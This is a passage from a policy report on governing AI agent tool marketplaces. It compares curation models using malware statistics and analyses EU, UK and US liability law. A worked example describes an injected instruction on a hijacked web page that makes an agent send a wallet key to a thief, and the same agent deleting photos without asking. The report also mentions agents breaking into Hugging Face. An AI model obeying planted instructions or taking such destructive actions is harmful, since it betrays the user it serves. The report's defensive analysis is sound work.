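A mistaken hold does relatively little damage, because the approved functions keep running. A publisher that urgently needs to change an approved function during an appeal has to withdraw the appeal, update the server and request a new scan. OpenAI says that correcting a valid finding is usually faster than appealing. Some publishers will probably rewrite a harmless description rather than argue about it, and counts of successful appeals will not include their cases.

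Operators can make appeals more credible by assigning each one to someone who did not make the original decision, and by publishing how many succeed and how long they take. EU law already requires some platforms to explain removals and hear complaints. Remote disabling would need the fastest appeals, because a mistake would stop the tool for every user at once. The vendor should keep the disabled files on the user's machine so that it can restore them as quickly as it disabled them.

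## Choosing between open, scanned and curated marketplaces

An operator can choose from four broad models: a permissive registry, an open marketplace with scanning, a reviewed directory and a private allowlist. Each can be judged by the number of harmful listings per thousand, the time taken to remove them, the cost of review, the number of legitimate tools kept out, and the power the operator gains. Nobody has published all five measures for any agent marketplace, and much of the evidence therefore comes from phone apps and an earlier kind of ChatGPT add-on.

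### Malware outside the official stores

In August 2025, Google reported on the Android Developers Blog that it had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Play. By March 2026, Forsythe put the figure at over 90 times for "sideloaded sources". Neither post explains the method. Malware outside Play may have increased, but the ratio would also rise if Google had widened its definition or if its scanner on users' phones had got better at finding such apps. Google says the scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in one year. If every slightly altered copy counts as a new app, a few busy attackers could account for many of them.

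Older figures published with their unit of measurement give much smaller ratios. In Google's Android security report for 2018, harmful apps affected 0.08% of devices that used only Play and eight times that share of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. Kotzias and colleagues counted installations in 2019 and found that 3.8% of those from the web were unwanted, about six times the rate on Play. A ratio of six to eight is probably a better starting point than 90 for estimating the risk of leaving the official store, although some of the gap comes from the kind of people who leave.

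Alternative stores also differ greatly from each other. *Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared Google Play with 16 Chinese Android stores, using a crawl from August 2017. The share of apps flagged as malware by at least ten antivirus engines was 2.09% on Play, 4.71% in Huawei's store and 24.01% in PC Online's. Fourteen of the Chinese stores said they vetted apps before publication, and seven of those said that people took part. The average malware rate was 11.1% both for those seven and for the seven without human inspection, so users could learn very little from a store's promise of human review.

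Lenovo's store, which accepted apps only from registered companies, had the second-lowest rate of the 16, at 7.53%. This is some evidence for requiring a legal identity, though weak because it comes from one store. Eight months later, over 84% of the flagged apps were gone from Play, compared with less than half at each of the Chinese stores the researchers rechecked.

### Reviewed and open catalogues of AI tools

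*GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, is a dated study of OpenAI's GPT Store. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT customised with a builder's own instructions, files and connections to outside services. The researchers collected 755,297 of them between March and October 2024. Using a language model and human reviewers, they found 2,051 whose names, descriptions or suggested prompts broke OpenAI's rules on matters such as fraud and illegal activity. That is 2.7 per thousand, despite OpenAI's automated and human review.

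This figure is not a malware rate, because about 80% of the 2,051 GPTs used no tools and could do little beyond producing forbidden content. The count also leaves out GPTs that hid their purpose. A separate check found 446 GPTs that pointed to domains with a malicious reputation, some of them posing as services such as trading platforms. Within two weeks, OpenAI removed 1,316 of the first 1,804 GPTs that the researchers reported, but five builders then made new versions of theirs.

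Pandey and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct comparison for today's skills. According to its documentation, skillsmp scans skills when people install them. The researchers found no documented requirement for review before publication on ClawHub, although it does scan releases. Yet 6.6% of skillsmp listings showed signs of a threat, compared with 3.6% on ClawHub. The researchers concluded only that "no gating policy is visible in these rates".

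That caution is justified because ClawHub's rate was 6.3% before the team added more listings, chosen by download count, and because publishers with many listings weigh heavily in the skillsmp figure. About a third of the listings with any threat signal were hacking tools openly labeled as such. The order reversed when the team measured how much damage a skill could do. By that measure, 65.6% of ClawHub's listings carried some risk, compared with 39.0% of skillsmp's.

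Strict entry rules do not guarantee quick removal. PyPI, which lets anyone publish, resolves most malware reports within a day, while the Chrome Web Store, which reviews submissions, typically took months to remove malicious versions. The actual difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because PyPI's time is measured from the report and Chrome's from the release.

### The case against tight curation

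An operator that can refuse a tool for safety reasons can also refuse it for commercial ones, and can charge for access. Under the EU terms that took effect in October 2026, Apple takes 26% of in-app purchases in App Store apps, or 15% from most developers. The Coalition for App Fairness, a developers' lobby, accused Apple in its *DMA Health Check* (2026) of using a warning screen to discourage people from following links out of an app to buy elsewhere. Such a warning may protect some users from fraud while also protecting Apple's income.

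Review can also delay urgent fixes. Tsai's *FSF EU Notarization Complaint* describes frequent errors when submitting Mac software for Apple's automated check. One reader replied that an app suddenly went into a slower queue after passing for years, which blocked new versions for a day or two. These are two developers' experiences, so they do not show how common the delays are.

Agent vendors that run their own directories have a conflict of interest when someone submits a tool that competes with one of their paid features or helps users move to a rival model. Strict rules can also exclude whole categories of honest tools. For example, Anthropic's ban on connectors that transfer money excludes careful banks as well as fraudsters.

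Apple replies that looser rules expose people to harm. MacRumors' *Apple Calls Out EU for Contradictory App Store Rules* (2025) reports its argument that EU law "exposes users to fraud and scams" on other companies' platforms. It also reports that in 2024 Apple rejected 115,000 apps for unsafe experiences and removed 37,000 for fraud. Those figures suggest that review is useful, but they do not show how many of the same apps a lighter check would have caught.

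### Apple's notarisation of apps from rival stores

Apple already requires iPhone apps from rival stores and developers' own websites in the European Union to pass a lighter check, which it calls notarisation. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow rival stores there. Apple lost a court challenge to the rules in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026).

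Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes the process, in which software and human reviewers check each submitted app against a shorter version of the App Store guidelines. The app must work, describe itself and its costs accurately, contain no malware, promote no physical harm, and collect no private data without the user's knowledge. Apple does not apply its other rules on content and commerce. It then signs the app, and the phone checks during installation that nobody has altered it. If Apple later identifies the app as known malware, it can block new installations and stop existing copies from opening.

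Apple also decides who may run a rival store. An operator can qualify in several ways, such as passing a financial audit, being a non-profit organisation or providing a $1 million letter of credit. Apple takes 5% of digital sales in apps that it does not distribute.

Neither that page nor Apple (2026), which announced the current terms, gives figures on how many harmful apps notarisation catches or misses. Apple defends keeping the check on the grounds that no store operator vouches for an app on a website, so an attacker could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. This is plausible, since the cloned skills on skills.sh lasted 22 days. But the MySupport spyware passed full App Store review, so notarisation, which is a narrower check, would probably have missed it too.

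The best-documented complaints concern apps that nobody has accused of being malware. heise online's *Despite EU rules* reports that Apple kept Mini vMac, an emulator of 1980s Macintosh computers, out of the rival store AltStore PAL by refusing to notarise it. Apple cited a licence violation, which has little to do with malware or fraud. In August 2025 the file-sharing app iTorrent disappeared from the same store. According to ITC.ua, its developer first blamed the store, then found that Apple had withdrawn the app's right to alternative distribution. iDrop News' *Think EU App Stores Break Apple’s Control?* notes that AltStore PAL's purpose was to carry apps that Apple had turned away.

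The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil-rights organisation, asked the European Commission to investigate notarisation, an issue an earlier case had left open. The Free Software Foundation Europe, in a statement that Tsai quotes, prefers the approach of F-Droid, where volunteers vet open-source apps and outsiders can rebuild an app from its code to check that it matches. That approach suits software whose code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild a remote MCP server. Apple says its August 2026 terms settled its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution, and notarisation remains. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, thinks the EU "got tricked or surrendered".

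An agent vendor could copy the useful part of Apple's notarisation by checking every tool for malware, whichever marketplace it came from, and disabling those it confirms as harmful. To avoid disputes like Apple's, it would have to check only for security problems on a published list and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

### Mixing the models

The MCP Registry is already the base of a mixed system, since stricter catalogues can copy the entries they want from it. A publisher refused by one catalogue can still reach users through another, so no single operator controls access. This works less well if most people see only one agent vendor's catalogue, or if a catalogue keeps listing an entry that the registry has deleted.

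Trust labels let one marketplace apply two standards, as Anthropic does with its Community and Verified connectors. A label would be more useful if the agent acted on it, for example by confining Community tools to a sandbox and asking the user before each data transfer.

A private allowlist is the strictest layer, and its protection depends on what the list names. GitHub's version names marketplaces, so a company that approves a large open one also approves anything added to it later. Naming individual tools and versions is safer, and the work is manageable because the list is short. If a company approves 40 skills, spends half an hour reading each, and spends ten minutes on each skill's four updates a year, the work takes about 47 hours in the first year. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* suggests what to look for, including outside addresses that lead somewhere unexpected and instructions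 that read sensitive data and then send it out. Employees who need a skill that isn't on the list have to wait for approval, and may install it on a personal computer instead.

### When scanning is a paid feature

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic scans skills and plugins for malicious code only for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this for skills and plugins that people upload. Claude reviews each upload, usually within two minutes, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. A fail blocks the tool unless someone with the right permission overrides it. Skills themselves are available on every plan, including the free one, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*. Connectors in Anthropic's public directory go through automated checks before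 listing, whatever the user's plan.

Anthropic doesn't explain the limit on its page. The company may want to test the scanner on organisations whose administrators can handle mistaken blocks, and each scan costs money to run. But Enterprise customers pay nothing extra for scanning, and Anthropic stores the results so that it can return them almost immediately when the same skill is uploaded again. It could use those results to block known malicious skills for everyone at little cost, without revealing who had uploaded them.

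The scan currently protects mostly companies that are more likely to have security staff. According to Novaknown, the Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, and administrators on the smaller Team plan cannot see the files of skills that employees create. A ten-person accountancy firm must therefore rely on each employee to read unfamiliar code, and a theft would also expose its clients. Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft, which at no charge scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for malware and removes blocked ones from users' machines.

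Even for paying customers, the scan skips MCP servers and anything already installed when it was switched on. It also excludes organisations that use their own encryption keys, zero data retention or the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so some hospitals and banks may have to do their own checking. Vendors can reasonably charge for audit logs and custom rules, but basic malware checks protect other people as well as the customer, so anyone who can install tools should get those checks at no extra charge.

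### Matching the model to the marketplace

The first table compares the four models on the five tests. Several cells have no figure, and the figures for harmful listings measure different things.

| Test | Permissive registry | Open marketplace with scanning | Reviewed directory | Private allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful listings per thousand | No figure | 1.6 confirmed malicious on ClawHub, June 2026 | 2.7 rule-breaking in the GPT Store, 2024; none for current directories | No figure |
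| Time to removal | No figure | No current figure | 73% of reported GPTs within two weeks, 2024 | As soon as the employer edits the list |
| Cost of review | Very low; other catalogues bear it | About 2,080 hours to check one scanner's flags on 65,175 skills, if 1% are harmful | No figure | About 47 hours in the first year for 40 skills, then about 27 a year, in the invented example |
| Honest tools kept out | Very few | Almost 19% if the operator rejected everything that scanner flagged | No figure | Every tool the employer has not named |
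| Operator's power | Low, since others can copy the entries | Moderate, since publishers can list elsewhere | High, especially if the operator makes the agent | High over staff only |

A hobby registry cannot review everything, but its users can often read code. A consumer assistant serves people who can't be expected to judge a skill. Its vendor controls the software that runs the tools, so it can both review and confine them. A regulated firm needs few tools and has to know exactly what each one does with its data.

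| Operator | Model that fits | Safeguards to add | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby registry | Permissive registry | Name checks, free malware scans, trusted reporters and a quick way to hold a listing | A campaign like ClawHavoc, or an agent vendor offering the whole catalogue to ordinary users, would justify scanning before publication |
| Consumer assistant | Reviewed directory | Sandbox by default, malware scans on every plan, outside appeals, and a slower route for unlisted tools | An enforced sandbox that works well would justify a more open marketplace; evidence of blocked rivals would justify independent control of listing decisions |
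| Regulated firm | Private allowlist of exact versions | Limited network access, review of each update, and a fast process for staff requests | Demand for hundreds of tools, or staff often bypassing the list, would justify paying for an independently reviewed catalogue |

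## Liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. Three other EU laws affect agent tools, but none is mainly about compensating victims. The Digital Services Act shields marketplace operators from liability for other people's uploads on certain conditions, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for software makers, and the AI Act regulates AI models and systems.

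It covers products that reach the market after 8 December, and older ones stay under rules from 1985. But a substantial update counts as a new product, according to recital 40, so an agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major upgrade. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They guide courts but do not bind them.)

### Which tools are products

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or reaches the user as an online service, so an MCP server is a product wherever it runs.

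Skills are harder to classify, because the same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and most skills consist only of text. A court could treat a text-only skill as a kind of manual, or it could treat the skill as software, since an agent carries out the instructions and the recital is about damage that software causes "through its execution". The second reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, because under the first an author could avoid liability by writing instructions in English instead of Python.

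Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, uploading such software to an open repository does not make it commercial, but charging a price does, and so does requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive therefore does not cover a hobbyist's open-source skill, but it may cover a company's free connector, because Article 4(7) includes products that a business gives away. If a company builds the hobbyist's skill into its own commercial plugin, the company is liable for the skill's defects and the hobbyist is not (recital 15).

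### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 limits their claims to death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Recital 20 gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive. The victim can recover the cost of restoring the files, but gets nothing if they can restore them from a backup for free.

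The directive does not cover the loss of data that the victim uses for work, even partly (recital 22). A wedding photographer who keeps client pictures and family pictures in one folder could claim for the family pictures at most, and a company that loses its customer records has no claim under the directive. The rule for physical property is more generous, since a laptop loses protection only if its owner uses it exclusively for work.

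Stolen money is the largest gap in liability for agent tools. Under recital 24, pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, and recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data. Most known attacks on agent marketplaces stole passwords, keys or cryptocurrency. A thief who copies a wallet's private key and transfers the coins has not destroyed any data, so the owner would not have a claim on that basis. If a badly written skill instead deleted the only copy of the key, the owner could argue that the lost coins were a material loss resulting from destroyed data, which Article 6(2) covers.

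### What the publisher, vendor and operator owe

A commercial publisher is the manufacturer of its tool and is liable for its defects under Article 8(1). It can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the cause was an update, or a missing security update, within the manufacturer's control. A publisher whose own update makes a safe tool defective is therefore still liable. A publisher whose account was hijacked could argue that it never put the harmful version on the market. Its victims might reply that weak account security made the product defective from the start.

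The agent vendor is liable for its own agent. It is also liable for a defective third-party component if it authorised or consented to the connection (Articles 4(5) and 8(1)). Under Recital 18, a vendor does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component, so letting users copy any skill into a folder is probably not consent. By contrast, Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from a third party's website. The television's maker is liable for the app's defects alongside the app's maker.

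Directories run by agent vendors fall between these examples. OpenAI approves each function that ChatGPT may use, which looks more like consent than an open folder does. Because the directive has no clause protecting voluntary checks, a vendor could increase its risk of liability by reviewing tools carefully. Careful review could still be worthwhile, since the vendor pays only when a defective tool causes a loss the directive covers.

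A marketplace operator that supplies tools as part of its business may be a distributor. If the victim cannot identify a liable business in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month (Article 8(3)). An operator that knows only the publisher's GitHub account would struggle to answer. Even a verified legal name may not be enough if the publisher is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there.

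An operator that only connects consumers with traders has more protection. Under Article 8(4), it is liable only if it also presents the tool in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the operator, or someone under its control, provides it. Showing the publisher's name clearly on each listing should make that hard to prove. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Denmark plans to keep an additional rule under which, once a victim proves the defect, damage and causal link, the distributor has to show that it did not make the product dangerous.

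### Proving a claim

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The victim does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

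Article 15 bars businesses from limiting this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in a marketplace's terms has no effect on a claim under the directive. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the liability of a business whose product was defective (Article 13), but the victim's own negligence can. Recital 55 gives the example of a user who fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new rules to lead to more claims.

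Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and victims may have to wait longer in countries that are late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken only first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries have probably adopted laws since. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

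### How an operator keeps its safe harbour

Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a hosting provider, meaning a service that stores information at its users' request, is not liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly after finding out. In damages claims, the provider also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

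An operator can gain knowledge of illegal content from its own checks as well as from outside reports (recital 22). Knowing in general that some listings are harmful is not enough, and a routine scanner flag probably isn't either, because many are false alarms. An operator would be in a much weaker position if its scanner labelled a specific skill as malicious and it left the skill available for a week. Article 7 stops operators from losing the safe harbour solely because they look for illegal content, provided they act diligently and in good faith, which removes a strong reason not to scan.

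An operator that loses the safe harbour is liable only if the victim has a claim under some other law, such as the Product Liability Directive or a country's negligence rules (recital 17).

The operator's other duties depend on the type and size of the service:

| Duty | Article | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports of illegal content from anyone | 16 | All hosting providers |
| Give publishers reasons for a removal or ban | 17 | All hosting providers |
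| Hear complaints against those decisions | 20 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms |
| Verify traders' identity and contact details | 30 | Platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, except micro and small firms |
| Warn consumers who bought an illegal product | 32 | The same platforms, with the same exception |

A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The exceptions therefore cover many independent catalogues, including some with very large audiences. Article 16 matters most for removing malware, because a report counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful operator to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by an operator's breach of these duties.

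Article 8 prohibits any general duty on operators to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity. An authority can order an operator to remove a particular skill, but national lawmakers cannot require ClawHub to inspect every upload.

### Is a free skill catalogue an online platform?

An online platform is a hosting service that also distributes its users' information to the public. ClawHub appears to be one, since publishers upload skills and anyone can download them. The MCP Registry stores only descriptions of servers, but these are also information that publishers ask it to distribute.

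A catalogue built by crawling GitHub, such as skillsmp, may not meet the definition of an online platform. Under Recital 14, information counts as distributed to the public only if the person who supplied it directly requested this, and developers of crawled skills may not know that the listing exists. Such a catalogue resembles a search engine, which can still qualify for a safe harbour depending on how it works.

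Free directories raise a second difficulty, because the Act covers services "normally provided for remuneration" (recital 5). The user need not be the one who pays. In McFadden (2016), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a shop's free Wi-Fi could qualify if the shop offered it to advertise its goods. By the same reasoning, directories that help Anthropic and OpenAI sell subscriptions would probably qualify. A volunteer-run catalogue with no advertising, sponsors or paid service behind it might not, although a court could still include it because businesses normally run services of this kind for money.

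If volunteers fell outside the Act, they would avoid its duties but lose its safe harbour, and would depend on national law to protect them from claims over other people's skills. The Act places only a few duties on small catalogues, so their operators would probably be better off accepting them.

### Security duties for makers of tools

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers to design secure products and fix vulnerabilities. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe security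 incidents, including those that could put malicious code into a product, so Cyberhaven would have to report its hijacking if it happened today.

These reporting duties suit honest companies with a security problem. A publisher who hides a credential stealer in a skill will not report it, and the operator that finds it has no duty to report it because it only hosts the skill.

The Act also leaves out many tools. It defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software*. A skill written entirely in English does not obviously contain any code. The Act excludes open-source software if its maker doesn't earn money from it (recital 18). It covers a remote server only if a product needs the server to work and the product's maker is responsible for the server's development (recitals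 11 and 12).

Hosting open-source packages does not by itself make a marketplace operator a distributor under the Act. If the operator supplies software as part of a business, it will have to check that the manufacturer has met certain formal requirements and stop supplying a product it has reason to think breaks the rules (Article 20). These duties require much less than the review that Apple or OpenAI already carries out.

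The Act has a lighter regime for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source products meant for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation could be a steward of the OpenClaw agent, though not of every skill on ClawHub. A steward's main duty under Article 24 is to keep a documented policy that encourages secure development and vulnerability reporting (SpringLex, *Obligations of open-source software stewards*). Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking the Act.

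Victims cannot claim compensation under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it can help them win claims under the Product Liability Directive. Under Article 10(2) of the Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a victim could rely on this presumption when a vendor has failed to fix a known vulnerability in its agent.

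The AI Act contains few rules on third-party tools. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, so that the provider gets the information it needs, but exempts suppliers who publish under a free and open licence. Article 25(1) may matter more, because anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A publisher whose plugin turns a general agent into a system for ranking job applicants might fall under this rule. The Act does not give injured people a right to compensation.

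### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sue under national negligence law, where the victim has to prove fault. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Because national law decides which losses count, the directive could have helped some businesses and some people who had lost money, whom the Product Liability Directive does not help. But it would not have created a new right to compensation, and claims would still have required the defendant to be at fault.

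On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive AI liability rules, and the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called their withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development, which would apply to incidents like OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

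The Commission seems to agree with Kokalari. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that month that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The Act may be enough to prevent harm, but it does not decide who pays after a loss. The debate was also mostly about companies that develop AI models, and a new law aimed at them could leave the liability of a careless skill publisher or marketplace operator unchanged.

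### The United Kingdom

The UK's main product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, defines a product as goods or electricity, which probably excludes software that a user downloads. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new EU directive by 9 December, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, so consumers there may soon be able to bring claims that consumers in the rest of the UK cannot.

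People in the rest of the UK can sometimes use the Consumer Rights Act 2015 instead. Under section 46, a business that supplies digital content under a contract must repair or pay for damage to the consumer's device or other digital content if reasonable care would have prevented it. This could cover an agent sold by subscription that deletes a consumer's files. Section 46 does not cover hobbyists because they are not traders.

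In December 2022 the UK government published a code of practice for app store operators and app developers. Under the code, operators should check apps for security problems before listing them, and give users and researchers a way to report malicious ones. Once an operator confirms that an app is clearly malicious, it should remove the app within 48 hours and review the developer's other apps. If a developer hasn't updated an app for two years, the operator should ask the developer whether the app is still supported, and consider removing it if there is no reply within 30 days.

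The code is voluntary, although parts of it repeat existing duties in data protection law. The delays reported by security researchers don't show how well stores have followed it, because the 48-hour deadline for removal starts only when the operator confirms the problem. Apple removed the MySupport spyware after about six months, but a store could take that long and still comply. To check compliance, outsiders would need each store to publish when it received a report, confirmed the harm and removed the app.

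The government wrote the code for app stores, so it does not fit a catalogue of text files well. ClawHub already scans uploads and accepts reports, as the code recommends, but it has no deadline for removals. The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to others and would fall well short of the code's recommendations.

### Deleted photos and an empty wallet

Suppose that in January 2027 a woman in Vilnius installs a free skill for organising photos, which a student wrote for fun and published under an open-source licence. She found it in a catalogue that two volunteers run without advertising or donations, and she uses it with an agent that costs her €20 a month.

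The skill tells the agent to clear out "old files" and to follow the latest instructions on a web page. The agent permanently deletes 20 years of family photos without asking. A thief has taken over the web page and added an instruction to send the private key of the user's cryptocurrency wallet to an outside address. The thief then transfers coins worth €9,000. A data recovery firm offers to restore the photos for €600.

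The student owes her nothing under the Product Liability Directive, because the skill is non-commercial open-source software. The volunteers are probably not distributors, since they don't supply software as a business, and the rule for online platforms covers only contracts with traders. She could still claim against the agent vendor, but it probably did not consent to the skill merely by letting users add one, so she would have to show that the agent itself was defective. She could argue that people are entitled to expect an agent to ask before permanently deleting thousands of personal files. The vendor could reply that she had switched off the agent's confirmation prompts, and the court might then reduce or refuse her compensation.

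If she wins, the vendor owes her the €600. If the photos cannot be recovered, she may get less, because family pictures have almost no market value and any claim for distress would depend on Lithuanian law. She gets nothing for the €9,000 under the directive, even if the agent was defective, because the theft destroyed neither property nor data.

| Law | Student | Volunteers | Agent vendor | What the consumer gets |
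|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Probably nothing | The cost of restoring the photos, if the agent was defective | Up to €600, and nothing for the wallet |
| Digital Services Act | Nothing to her | If it applies, a way to report the skill and quick removal once they know | Nothing, as the vendor did not host the skill | Usually nothing |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing | Nothing for hosting alone | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities, and secure design from December 2027 | Evidence that may help her other claims |
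| AI Act | Nothing | Nothing | No duty to compensate her | Nothing |

She could still sue under Lithuania's ordinary negligence law. The student was careless to let a web page outside the skill control what it does, but may be unable to pay. She would have a more plausible claim against the volunteers if they had ignored an earlier report about the skill, because the safe harbour would no longer protect them. She would still have to prove that removing the skill in time would have prevented her loss. The thief is liable for the full loss but may never be found.

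A few changes to the story would improve her position. If the student had worked for a company that used the skill to promote a paid service, the company would be liable as the skill's manufacturer, but still only for the photos. If the vendor had advertised the skill as part of its agent, it would be liable for the skill's defects too. If the thief had emptied her bank account instead of her wallet, EU payment law would generally require the bank to refund payments she had not authorised, unless she had been grossly negligent.

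## Liability in the United States

An American marketplace operator can often leave a reported malicious skill in its catalogue without becoming liable for it, whereas in the EU it could lose its safe harbour. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides this protection, but only for other people's content, so victims are more likely to succeed when they sue over something the operator itself said, sold or designed.

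### Why Section 230 protects platforms

Before 1996, an online service that removed bad material could face more legal risk than one that did nothing. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter in one of its forums, because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it screened its message boards for offensive content. EPIC, a privacy group that usually argues for a narrow reading of Section 230, calls this the "moderator's dilemma" in *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation*, because a company had to remove everything harmful, remove nothing or stop hosting other people's content.

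The Act bars treating the provider of an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. Courts turn this into a three-part test, which *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) applies in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Section 230 blocks a claim if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. A skill catalogue easily meets the first condition. It usually meets the third because third parties write the skills, so most arguments are about whether the claim treats the catalogue as a publisher or speaker.

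Whether a service knows about the content makes little difference to its liability. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), another federal appeals court protected AOL even though the victim had complained about the posts. The court reasoned that services would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint.

A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a publisher would struggle to win damages over an honest takedown. But in Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes (2019), the Ninth Circuit withheld this protection from a security company that had allegedly blocked a competitor's program to gain an advantage. An agent vendor that removed a rival's plugin could face the same accusation.

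### Fake wallets in the App Store

Diep v. Apple is the closest case to a malicious skill in a marketplace. According to the trial ruling by the Northern District of California, Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus from the App Store in March 2021, believing it was a version of a real cryptocurrency wallet. She entered her private key and later found her coins were gone. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things*, puts the losses at $5,000 for Diep and $500,000 for her fellow plaintiff, Ryumei Nagao.

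The trial court dismissed the case in 2022 under Section 230 and, according to the law firm Proskauer, also enforced a clause in Apple's user terms limiting its liability for third-party apps. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed that Section 230 blocked five of the claims, which Communications Litigation Today's *9th Circuit Panel Remands ‘Toast Plus’ Consumer Protection Claims vs. Apple* (2024) describes as permanently dismissed. In *Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the court reasoned that Section 230 does not apply to the three consumer protection claims because they concerned Apple's own statements, such as its description of the App Store as "a safe and trusted place". The plaintiffs had not described these claims in enough detail, but the court let them try again. No published ruling on whether Apple's statements were false seems to have followed, and the appeal decision does not bind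 other courts.

Three other customers are now making the same argument in *Ramirez et al v Apple Inc* (2026), that Apple won people's trust by promising rigorous review and then failed to review apps properly. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Over Fake Bitcoin Wallet Scam in App* (2026) reports that they lost a total of $1.8 million to a fake copy of Sparrow Wallet. Cult of Mac lists claims for fraudulent and negligent misrepresentation, for breach of three states' consumer laws, and for failing to warn users. Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed* reports that in October Apple asked a judge to dismiss a suit over fake wallets, probably this one, arguing that the suit blames it for what criminals did.

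Apple can point to a recent ruling in Google's favour. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in late September a California federal judge dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its Play store as safe, holding that Section 230 barred them. The plaintiffs may rewrite their complaint. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Diep. The two courts may have differed over how closely the advertising claims depended on the store's choice of which apps to list, and a higher court will probably have to settle the question.

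### Payments, recommendations and design

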